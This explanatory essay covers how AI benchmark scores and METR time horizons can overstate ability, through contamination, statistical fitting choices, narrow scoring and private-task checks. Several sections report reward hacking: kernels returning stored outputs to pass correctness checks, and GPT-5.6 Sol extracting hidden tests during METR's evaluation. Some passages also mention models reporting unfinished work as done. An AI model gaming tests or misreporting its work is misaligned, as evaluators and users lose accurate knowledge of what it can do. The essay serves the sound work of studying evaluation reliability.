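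*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* predicted a much higher figure for the same model. It used Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, on which progress appeared to have sped up by a factor of 4.28. At that pace, two months equal about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. With a doubling every three months, that is 2.86 doublings, which raises Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours. A METR measurement of 50 hours would therefore have been implausibly high by Donahue's method but disappointing by this one. The upper end of METR's actual interval was 55 hours, which weakly favours the lower prediction.

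An index is also an average, so two models with different strengths can get the same score. Meta's Muse Spark scored about the same as Opus 4.5 on Donahue's index, partly because it was strong on images and health questions. He expected it to have a horizon of about 5 hours too, but noted that it trailed Opus 4.6 on the tests of autonomous work that matter most for METR's tasks. A residual can therefore come from a real difference in what the models are good at. Donahue suggests this as an explanation for Opus 4.6's residual, because Anthropic may have trained it specifically for long autonomous tasks.

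### The trend over past models

A trend predicts a new model's result from its release date alone. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the revised suite. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, the best model should by then have reached

5.3 × 2^(73/131) ≈ 7.8 hours

METR's estimate of 12 hours was 50% higher than expected. Because the estimate had a wide uncertainty interval, this was mildly surprising but no reason to reject the result.

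The expected result depends heavily on which past models the trend includes. When Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, while the 131-day doubling time gives about 45 hours. A 45-hour result in December would have been close to the second estimate but more than twice the first. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and put her 80th percentile at 40 hours, but by March she was guessing that agents would pass 100 hours.

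Some measurement errors affect a comparison with the trend less than a comparison with an outside standard. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although individual horizons changed far more. If METR's human times are all too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and a new model's lead over the trend stays the same. But the error would matter a great deal to someone comparing a horizon with their own experience of how long jobs take.

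A jump's starting point also affects how surprising it is. Given what Nguyen and Fithian found about task difficulty, a tenfold jump from 3 minutes is less surprising than one from half an hour.

An evaluator's impression may draw on things that no index or trend includes, such as how a model recovers from its mistakes. But evaluators usually don't give a margin of error for their impressions. A time horizon above 20 hours for Opus 4.5 would have surprised METR, but readers can't tell whether 15 hours would have as well.

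### Twyman's law and the winner's curse

Twyman's law, named after the British audience researcher Tony Twyman, is a rule of thumb that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. It became well known through online experiments, in which a company shows different versions of a website to different users. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), a handbook by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, has a chapter on it. Kohavi and his colleagues at Microsoft once saw searches per user rise by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30% on the search engine Bing. The cause was a bug that showed people very poor results, so they searched again and clicked on more advertisements.

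The law can hold even for a test that is almost always right. Suppose a benchmark receives 10,000 kernels, of which 10 really are a hundred times faster than the reference and 50 only appear to be because of a fault in the test. The test is wrong about 0.5% of all kernels, but about 83% of those it measures as a hundred times faster, because real speed-ups of that size are even rarer than the test's errors.

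In early runs, the agent in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) sometimes reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times because a kernel could return stored outputs after its first run and still pass the correctness check.

High scores can also mislead when the test has no flaws. The highest of many noisy results is probably an overestimate, because the top model is more likely than the others to have had good luck. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder for an oil field is probably the one who most overestimated the oil.

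METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. If ten models had the same true horizon and independent errors of that size, the best result would typically be about 72% too high, compared with 22% for two models. The real effect on METR's chart is smaller because all the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy suite raises all their results. METR notes that comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more precise than the individual intervals suggest.

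The curse is stronger when a developer tries many times and reports the best attempt. Budanaz and colleagues ran one model 20 times on the same kernel task with identical settings, and its speed-ups ranged from 0.51 (a slowdown) to 100. Reporting only the best run would describe that kernel accurately but make the model look much better than it usually is. They also cite a re-evaluation of four benchmarks in which kernels were timed again over 30 runs. Only 6.11% of the programs previously labelled as fast were significantly faster than the reference.

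An evaluator can correct for luck by moving the result towards the expectation:

best estimate = expected × (measured/expected)^w, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the typical error of the expectation and σ that of the measurement, both on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the expected horizon is 9 hours and the measured horizon is 12. If both are equally uncertain, w is one half and the best estimate is 10.4 hours. If the measurement's error is twice the expectation's, w is one fifth and the best estimate is 9.5 hours. The formula assumes ordinary random error, so it does not apply to a result like Sakana's, where a broken correctness check made the measurement meaningless.

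### How likely a real leap is

When the choice is between a real leap in ability and an error, Bayes' theorem shows how to combine the result with what the evaluator believed before. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that a new model was a real leap. If it was, it had an 80% chance of getting the high score. Other models reach the same score by error 5% of the time. Then:

probability of a leap = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 64%

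If other models reach the score by error 20% of the time, the probability of a leap is only 31%. The change in error rate alone takes the leap from more likely than not to unlikely, because the model, its score and the evaluator's prior belief are the same in both cases.

| Chance of a leap beforehand | Errors 1% of the time | Errors 5% of the time | Errors 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62% | 25% | 8% |
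| 10% | 90% | 64% | 31% |
| 30% | 97% | 87% | 63% |

Whether to believe a result depends at least as much on how often the test shows a leap when there wasn't one as on how surprising a leap would be. If that error rate is 1%, even someone who gave a leap a 2% chance should end up thinking it more likely than not. But someone who began at 10% should still think it more likely that there was no leap if the error rate is 20%.

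Evaluators often argue about whether a large jump in scores is believable, but they can more easily investigate the error rate by rechecking earlier high scores and counting how many drop. They need to know how often an ordinary model scores this high, which may differ greatly from the share of all results that are wrong.

Checking the result itself helps in the same way. Suppose the error rate is 20%, and the evaluator reruns the model on new inputs, which would catch three quarters of the errors without rejecting any real leaps. If the score holds up, the probability of a leap rises from 31% to 64%, because only 5% of ordinary models would have both scored this high and passed the rerun.

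### What exactly is in doubt

"Implausibly high" can describe the score itself, its error range or the claim drawn from it. Sakana's scores were wrong because some kernels hadn't done the required computation, and rerunning them was enough to show this. With Opus 4.5, METR doubted only the upper end of the error range, and rerunning the same tasks would have done little to resolve that doubt.

Sometimes the score and its range are both reasonable and only the claim is implausible. Suppose a company reads that Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, and decides to hand over every software job that would take an employee less than four hours. METR warns against exactly this inference. On the fitted curve, the model fails 29% of one-hour tasks. METR adds that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are costly and hard to spot.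 Odds of 49 to 1 correspond to a task length of

289 minutes × (1/49)^(1/0.585) ≈ 0.37 minutes, or 22 seconds

The 22-second figure is only a rough estimate. METR says that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, far more than it has. But the company's plan fails even if the true figure is a hundred times longer, about 37 minutes.

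The claim can also fail because the work is of a different kind. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, which casts no doubt on its software results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that forecasters had derived from Epoch's index with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from converting index scores into horizons. The rest could exist even if every benchmark score were correct, because most company work is messier than METR's tasks.

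## How a score can exceed the ability it stands for

A model can score higher than its ability warrants because it saw the answers in training, because it cheated, or because the scoring ignored part of the task. A time horizon can also be too high even when every run is graded correctly, because the statistical method gives a higher estimate than the results support. Reading the model's work makes some of these problems obvious, but others don't affect its behaviour, so using the model wouldn't reveal them.

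### Contamination

A model that has trained on a benchmark's solutions can answer from memory. If it has memorised a share c of the solutions, spread evenly over easy and hard tasks, and can really solve a share p of the tasks, then

score = c + (1 − c)·p

A model that can solve 60% of the tasks and has memorised 20% of the solutions scores 68% if the memorised solutions are spread evenly across the tasks it can and can't solve. In practice, a model may remember only a detail of a solution, which helps when the tests require that detail.

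OpenAI found this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing problems from 12 open-source Python projects. It released the set in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

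OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular implementation and rejected other correct fixes. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that were not in the problem description.

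Such flaws lower scores, but they also make contamination easier to spot. About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could solve any of them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and a model would have to solve 97% of the sound problems to reach 80.9%. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote from memory that Django, the web framework involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

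Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points. OpenAI does not estimate how much contamination raised scores overall. Some of the 31 successes may have been good guesses, but memory may also have helped on ordinary problems, where success would not have been surprising.

OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID alone. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment is good evidence that the models' training data included some of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

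OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model recited a complete fix. But OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, so its scores were unreliable even though it avoided most of the contamination.

A contaminated model should do worse on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. The drop is harder to see in hands-on use, because some of the memorised knowledge is useful. A model that has memorised Django's release notes is a better assistant for someone who works with Django. That person may find the benchmark score about right, while a programmer with a private codebase may find it inflated, and neither will learn why from using the model.

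### Reward hacking

A model can pass a task by reward hacking, which means exploiting a weakness in the evaluation or breaking the task's rules during the test. METR's reviewers examine runs that language models, keyword searches or staff have flagged, and by default they count cheating as failure.

That choice can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly once and cheating four times. Its success rate is 38% if cheating counts as failure, 88% if it counts as success, and 75% if the evaluator discards those runs. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly in those runs. Counting it as success credits the model with ability it did not show. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the others, and leaves nothing to score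 if it cheated every time.

The problem became acute in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run with the same type of scaffold. In some runs, the model had obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

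| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The suite has so few long tasks that counting cheating runs as successes leaves too few failures to bring the fitted curve down. When METR discarded those runs instead, it had no data for several informative long tasks, which explains why the upper bound was more than five working years.

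METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research. It judged Opus 4.5 similarly, but in that case it cited its staff's impressions. OpenAI supplied the other benchmark scores for its model and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

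The 11.3-hour estimate may still be too high, because undetected cheating counts as success, or too low, if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks on which it was caught cheating. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might have produced a different horizon for the same model.

If a model is reward hacking, its success rate on tasks outside the benchmark should fall when people check the results, but it may not fall if those tasks have automated scoring with the same weaknesses. In ordinary use, someone who runs the code will often notice that the model has reported an unfinished job as finished. But everyday requests usually have no hidden tests to exploit, so a model that cheats in evaluations may not cheat there, and its user would notice only that it is somewhat weaker than its score suggests.

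### Scoring narrower than the job

A model can pass a test without cheating and still leave part of the job undone. Automated tests usually check whether code works, but a software project also needs documentation, tests of its own and code that other people can maintain. Training may widen this gap, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is harder to use for qualities that software cannot check. According to Newsroom America, it has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

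METR first measured the gap in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, after excluding runs in which the model had found the original solution online. None was good enough to add to the project without changes.

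The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 11 of those 15 submissions had already failed the tests. Only four had passed, and even if half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, all four would be rejected one time in 16. The faults in those four are more informative. All of them lacked adequate tests and three lacked proper documentation, but only one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that they needed 26 minutes of human work each on average, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole job, so the model had saved some work, but less than a pass suggests.

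A larger follow-up came in March 2026. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers were not told who or what had written the patches, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests.

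The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently often disagree about what is acceptable, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model whose patches were approved for 34% of the problems would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automated ones on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Many of their objections were about code quality, but the tests had also missed that some patches broke other code or did not fix the original problem. The gap seemed to be growing by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this was weak. The estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included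 only models that had been the best at their release.

The study seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark. METR's maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI found flaws in more than half of the problems it audited. The results differ partly because OpenAI's reviewers asked whether the tests could reject a correct fix, while METR's maintainers checked whether they had. OpenAI also chose problems that a strong model had trouble solving, from all 12 projects. If wrongful rejections are more common than METR's small sample suggests, the true gap between test results and the maintainers' verdicts is smaller than 24 points.

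METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

Hands-on use is a good way to find this cause, because the user sees the whole piece of work and has to repair it. Tasks from outside the benchmark reveal it only if a person reviews the results, because automated tests on the new tasks will repeat the same error.

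### How the fitted curve can raise a horizon

The statistical causes are easiest to see in Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured horizon in March 2026. It failed so few long tasks that the shape of the fitted curve largely determined its result. That month METR published a re-analysis, prompted by the mistake in its regularization. Until March 3, the fitting procedure had maximised

C × log-likelihood − β², with C = 10

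The log-likelihood measures how well the curve matches the observed passes and failures, and the second term is the penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. The effect on the horizon depends on how strong the model is. Suppose that the data fix a strong model's success rate on one-hour tasks at 80%. Its horizon is then

h = 1 hour × 4^(1/β)

which is 10.1 hours for a slope of 0.6 and 12.4 hours for a slope of 0.55. A weak model that solves 20% of one-hour tasks moves the other way, from 6 minutes to just under 5. METR's correction therefore lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR raised C to 100,000, at which the penalty has practically no influence.

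The corrected curve still had a second problem, at the short end. METR tested it by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6 and fitting the curve again. This gave the model a better record than it had earned, so one might expect a longer horizon. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. It happened like this:

1. The fit heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure costs −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. That is 6.9 when the curve predicts 99.9% and 3.0 when it predicts 95%.
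2. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, on which a steep curve predicts almost certain success. If a model passes 90 of 100 such attempts, a curve that predicts 99.9% has a total cost of 69, while one that predicts 95% has a cost of 35. The procedure therefore chooses a flatter curve, unless it fits the other tasks much worse.
3. The curve has only one slope, so flattening it for short tasks also flattens it for long ones, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to pull it back down. As with the regularization mistake, this lengthens a strong model's horizon.
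4. Counting the short tasks as successes removes the reason for the flat slope. The curve steepens and reaches 50% sooner, at 9 hours. The 80% horizon almost doubles, to just over two hours.

The published horizons imply a slope of about 0.6 before the change and about 0.92 after it, which gives these success rates:

| Task length | As measured (horizon 12 hours) | Short tasks counted as successes (horizon 9 hours) |
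|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

The curves match at five hours and differ by less than two percentage points at one minute, yet that small difference is part of what adds three hours to the horizon. Opus 4.6 got a longer horizon partly because it was unreliable at trivial tasks. The same change made no substantial difference to other models, probably because they fail more of the long tasks, and those failures constrain the curve at the long end.

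METR tried several other curves that are less sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. One caps predicted success at 99.5%, and another gives all models the same slope. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the results. The shared-slope curve predicted them best, and it gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours.

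In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian also let the curve bend. Their first model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log t)

where α is the AI model's ability and f a spline, a smooth curve whose shape comes from the data. All AI models share f and β. Their second model uses item response theory to give each task its own difficulty, and allows for the fact that repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. If attempts were independent, a model should pass every attempt at a task or fail every one in about 60% of cases. In METR's data it did so in 83%.

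Both of their statistical models predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. The horizons changed most for older AI models, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values fell outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest AI models, the bending curves nearly coincided with the shared-slope curve, so the bend matters much less there than the choice between one slope for all models and a separate slope for each.

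Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with their own estimates of ability, which they had not yet converted into hours. After rescaling, the two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so METR's chart tracks relative ability well even where the number of hours is wrong.

None of this shows how the curve behaves beyond the longest tasks or how horizons will grow. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of progress to METR's data. The models matched the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

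### Errors in the task lengths

All these curves treat each task's length as exact. METR's re-analysis compared repeated human attempts and found that about 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length. For lengths estimated without a timed attempt, the factor was four. The longest listed times are probably overestimates on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated (the winner's curse).

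Such errors flatten the curve, because they put some easy tasks among the long ones and some hard tasks among the short ones. For a model near the top of the suite's range, this raises the 50% horizon. METR could not remove the noise, so it used a method called SIMEX, which adds more noise and extrapolates backwards. It created 200 data sets at each level of extra noise, fitted the curve to each and measured how fast the horizon grew. If doubling the noise multiplies the horizon by g, removing the noise should divide it by g:

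Opus 4.6: 12 hours / 1.57 ≈ 7.6 hours

That is a cut of 36%. METR's overall estimate of the reduction for Opus 4.6, using its standard type of curve, was 25% to 40%, but this is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. For the best models in general, METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A cruder check, which capped every task length at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%. Some horizons remained above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

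Applying all these reductions one after another would be wrong. With a shared slope, the noise correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, close to the 7.6 hours from the separate-slope curve. Both corrections mostly address the same problem, a curve that is too flat. The adjusted horizons stay inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the analysis, and just leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate by 40%.

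METR's omission of failed human attempts lowers horizons instead, because it leaves out many of the people who would have needed longest. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in two and four hours, and two give up after eight. METR's method counts only the two who finished and gives a task length of 2.8 hours. ErnestScribbler found that including the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If that holds for Opus 4.6, and the two corrections can be multiplied, 7.6 hours becomes 9.7 to 11.2 hours, which is closer to the original 12.

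The full increase is probably too large if, as METR believes, many of those failures were irrelevant. METR also notes that top engineers would be faster than the people it timed. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, those tasks would look too short compared with the rest, and even the doubling time could be wrong.

### What hands-on use cannot reveal

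Hands-on use cannot directly reveal a statistical error, because Opus 4.6 is the same model whichever curve METR fits to its results. The 12-hour and 9-hour curves would be hard to tell apart even with a careful test. They predict the same success rate on five-hour tasks, and distinguishing them with 30-hour tasks would take about 110 independent ones.

When contamination or reward hacking has inflated a score, a user may notice that the model is worse than its score but usually can't tell why, because poor prompting or work unlike the benchmark's would give the same impression. Narrow scoring is the only one of these causes that regularly leaves evidence a user can recognise: work that runs but needs repair.

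| Cause | Expected trace on off-suite tasks | Expected trace in hands-on use | Check that separates it from real ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Lower success on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty | Better with well-known projects than with private code | Compare public and unpublished tasks of equal difficulty |
| Reward hacking | Lower success when people verify the results | Unfinished work reported as done, or no trace | Read the runs and calculate the score under each treatment of cheating |
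| Narrow scoring | High success under automated tests, lower under human review | Work that runs but needs repair | Have experts review passing work blind, mixed with human work |
| Curve too flat | Fewer successes on very long tasks than the curve predicts | None | Fit a shared slope and test predictions on held-out tasks |
| Noisy task lengths | Lower success on long tasks with carefully measured times | None | Time more people on the longest tasks |
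| Failed human attempts left out (lowers the horizon) | Higher success than expected on tasks whose times include failed attempts | None | Record why people failed and include the relevant failures |

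## Unpublished tasks as evidence

A model can't pass a task from memory if the solution has never been public. Unpublished tasks are therefore the most direct check for contamination. They are much less useful for detecting other causes of inflated scores, and evaluators often have so few of them that the result depends largely on luck and on which tasks were chosen.

### What secrecy rules out

Memorised solutions raise a model's score on public tasks but not on unpublished ones of the same difficulty. An evaluator with both scores can work out c, the share of the public solutions that the model has memorised:

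c = (public score − unpublished score) / (1 − unpublished score)

If the public and unpublished tasks are equally hard, a model that scores 68% on the public ones and 60% on the unpublished ones has memorised 0.08/0.40, or 20%, of the public solutions. If the unpublished tasks are a little harder, so that the same model would score 64% on the public ones without memorisation, the memorised share is 0.04/0.36, or 11%. If it would score 68% without memorisation, the difference in difficulty explains the whole gap.

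Evaluators seldom know the difficulty of new tasks to within a few points. Matching tasks by how long they take people isn't enough, since Nguyen and Fithian found that a 30-minute task is hardly harder for AI models than a two-minute one. Difficulty can also be hard to predict. Anthropic built a test in which models had to exploit known bugs in Firefox, then made a second version without the two most exploitable bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the second version. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's staff guessed that the model had recognised the two bugs as promising but couldn't turn them into a working attack, and explored the others more thoroughly once those two were gone.

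Keeping tasks secret doesn't prevent a developer from training a model on similar ones. Whether this makes the score too high depends on what people use the score for. A model that has practised speeding up training code really is better at it, but it may not be better at research in general.

Unpublished tasks can also have scoring faults. Most of METR's suite is private, but METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. The model could access the tests from the computer it was working on, even though they weren't in its training data.

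### Ways to keep answers from a model

Evaluators can write private tasks as part of a suite, as METR does. The same people write and score the public and private tasks, which makes the two easier to compare. The drawback is that the evaluator reuses the private tasks for every new model, and each run sends their text to someone else's servers. METR runs its private tasks on open-weight models only through hosting companies that retain no data.

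A second option is to write a new version of a public test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style without help from language models. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to the original by the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, and checked that people found the two sets about equally hard.

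Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the unpublished copy of GSM8K than on the original, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 problems in each set, chance alone can produce a gap of about 4 points, so the largest drops were probably real, but chance could easily explain a drop of 2 points. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop further, but the relationship was loose (r² = 0.36), which suggests that memorised text was only part of the explanation. Even the models with large drops could solve many of the new problems, so their public scores were too high but still reflected some real ability.

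An evaluator can also use tasks that are newer than the model. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics competitions soon after the problems came out, and found strong signs of contamination in results on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for school students. New problems can still resemble old ones, though. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, found close relatives of several 2025 AIME problems that had been online for years. The AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so the score of a model that can solve 60% of such problems has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Later models can train on this year's problems, so each contest is only useful for a limited time.

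In CoBench, an internal test, Anthropic gives the model the company's codebase, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood on a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers solved later. The model can't find the answer in those files, but it could still have learned it from later records of the problem in its training data.

Finally, an evaluator can hold back a single task for occasional use. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has a task in which the candidate gets RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score highly. Dyno has tried it on 57 people since 2018. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.1 on it eight times, and the model beat the 75th percentile of the human participants on design and the 90th on prediction. Contamination is a very unlikely explanation because Dyno has not published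 the sequences or the objective.

Anthropic also tried a version in which each model received reports and scores from eight earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, and its predecessors improved on nearly all of them. These runs also had a 24-hour limit instead of two hours and twice as many tokens, so the reports and scores may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that an unpublished task could lose some of its value if past attempts leaked, even if the correct answer did not.

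### Comparing public and private results

An evaluator who doesn't know whether the private tasks are harder than the public ones can estimate the difference by running several models on both. If five models score 4 points lower on the private tasks and a sixth scores 15 points lower, the private tasks are probably about 4 points harder. The other 11 points of the sixth model's drop are specific to that model.

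CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has the data for this kind of comparison. For its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), it ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Because CAISI ran the models itself, it also didn't have to compare scores that developers had obtained with different prompts and tools.

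Private tests remain useful when a public one has become too easy. Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking challenges. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 of them, and the model succeeded every time. A perfect score doesn't measure the model's limit. Outside testers then tried the model on private cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built to be attacked. It was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed on a network that simulated industrial equipment.

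The simulated networks lacked active defenders, so success on one doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company. The model's performance was still rising when it reached its token limit, so it might have got further on the industrial network with more tokens. But its failure there gives some idea of the upper limit of its abilities, which Cybench could no longer do.

### Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks

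In March 2026, METR recalculated every model's time horizon using only the private tasks in its suite. This excluded all five RE-Bench problems, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and one of the 66 very short tasks, which are public. For most models, the 50% horizon rose or fell by no more than 5% to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Taken alone, this looks like contamination. The model was much better on the tasks it could have seen in training, and other models weren't. METR then listed the public tasks on which the previous model, Opus 4.5, had left room for improvement:

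| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: train a chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: code contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: fix embedding | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| HCAST: which does worse | 0% | 0% |

The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench. The average success rate on the four RE-Bench problems in the table rose from 25% to 97%. These problems are meant to take an expert about eight hours. The suite has few tasks of that length, so removing a handful of successes there can shift the fitted curve a lot.

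When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. The model did particularly well on other optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench, too. METR concluded that the scores seemed legitimate and that the drop mostly showed how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

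Anthropic's statement is weak evidence by itself, since a developer has a stake in the answer and may not know everything in its training data. The model's strength on other optimisation problems is more persuasive, because memorised RE-Bench solutions wouldn't explain it. RE-Bench had also been public for about a year when Opus 4.5 came out. That older model had a similar opportunity to learn the answers, yet it failed most of its attempts.

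Comparing Opus 4.6 with other models was not enough to establish contamination here, because it corrects for public tasks that are easier for every model but not for those that suit one model in particular. A better test would use new, private optimisation problems as hard as those in RE-Bench. If Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them too, its RE-Bench scores would reflect skill. If it did only as well as Opus 4.5, contamination would become much more likely.

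The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that had memorised some public answers would show no gap between its public and private scores if it happened to be unusually good at the private tasks.

The cause matters less to an evaluator who only needs a cautious figure. METR considered it reasonable to calculate the horizon from private tasks alone, and the result, 7 hours 11 minutes, lies within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Correcting that figure for noisy task lengths lowers it to 5 hours 20 minutes, barely inside the interval. Together, these two defensible analytical choices can more than halve the headline number without any evidence that the model did something wrong.

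### Tests of the Mythos models before release

For Anthropic's later models, evaluators have often had to work with a few unpublished tasks and a short period of access. Anthropic gave METR, Epoch AI and some unnamed partners access to Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it in April 2026. One of the outside tests used an unpublished machine-learning task with five key insights to discover. Mythos Preview found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. Anthropic reports the result in its system card, the document it publishes about a model's testing, but doesn't name the group that ran the test.

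The counts alone are weak evidence of a difference. If the six discoveries had been distributed at random among the ten possible places, Mythos Preview would have had four or more of them 26% of the time. All five insights also belong to one task, and finding one may make the next easier to find.

The task's designers learned more by reading the model's work. They saw it test hypotheses, debug failures and rediscover details they considered genuine insights. They also saw it misjudge which of its ideas were good, test too little and draw overconfident conclusions. Nobody had timed a person on the full task, but from human attempts at a simplified version, the testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement what the model had found.

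The testers treated the result as a lower bound because the model had been very short of time. But the task may also have made the model look more capable than it is, because it was well defined and gave quick, clear feedback, unlike much research. The evidence therefore supported a large improvement over Opus 4.6 on this type of problem, but showed much less about research in general.

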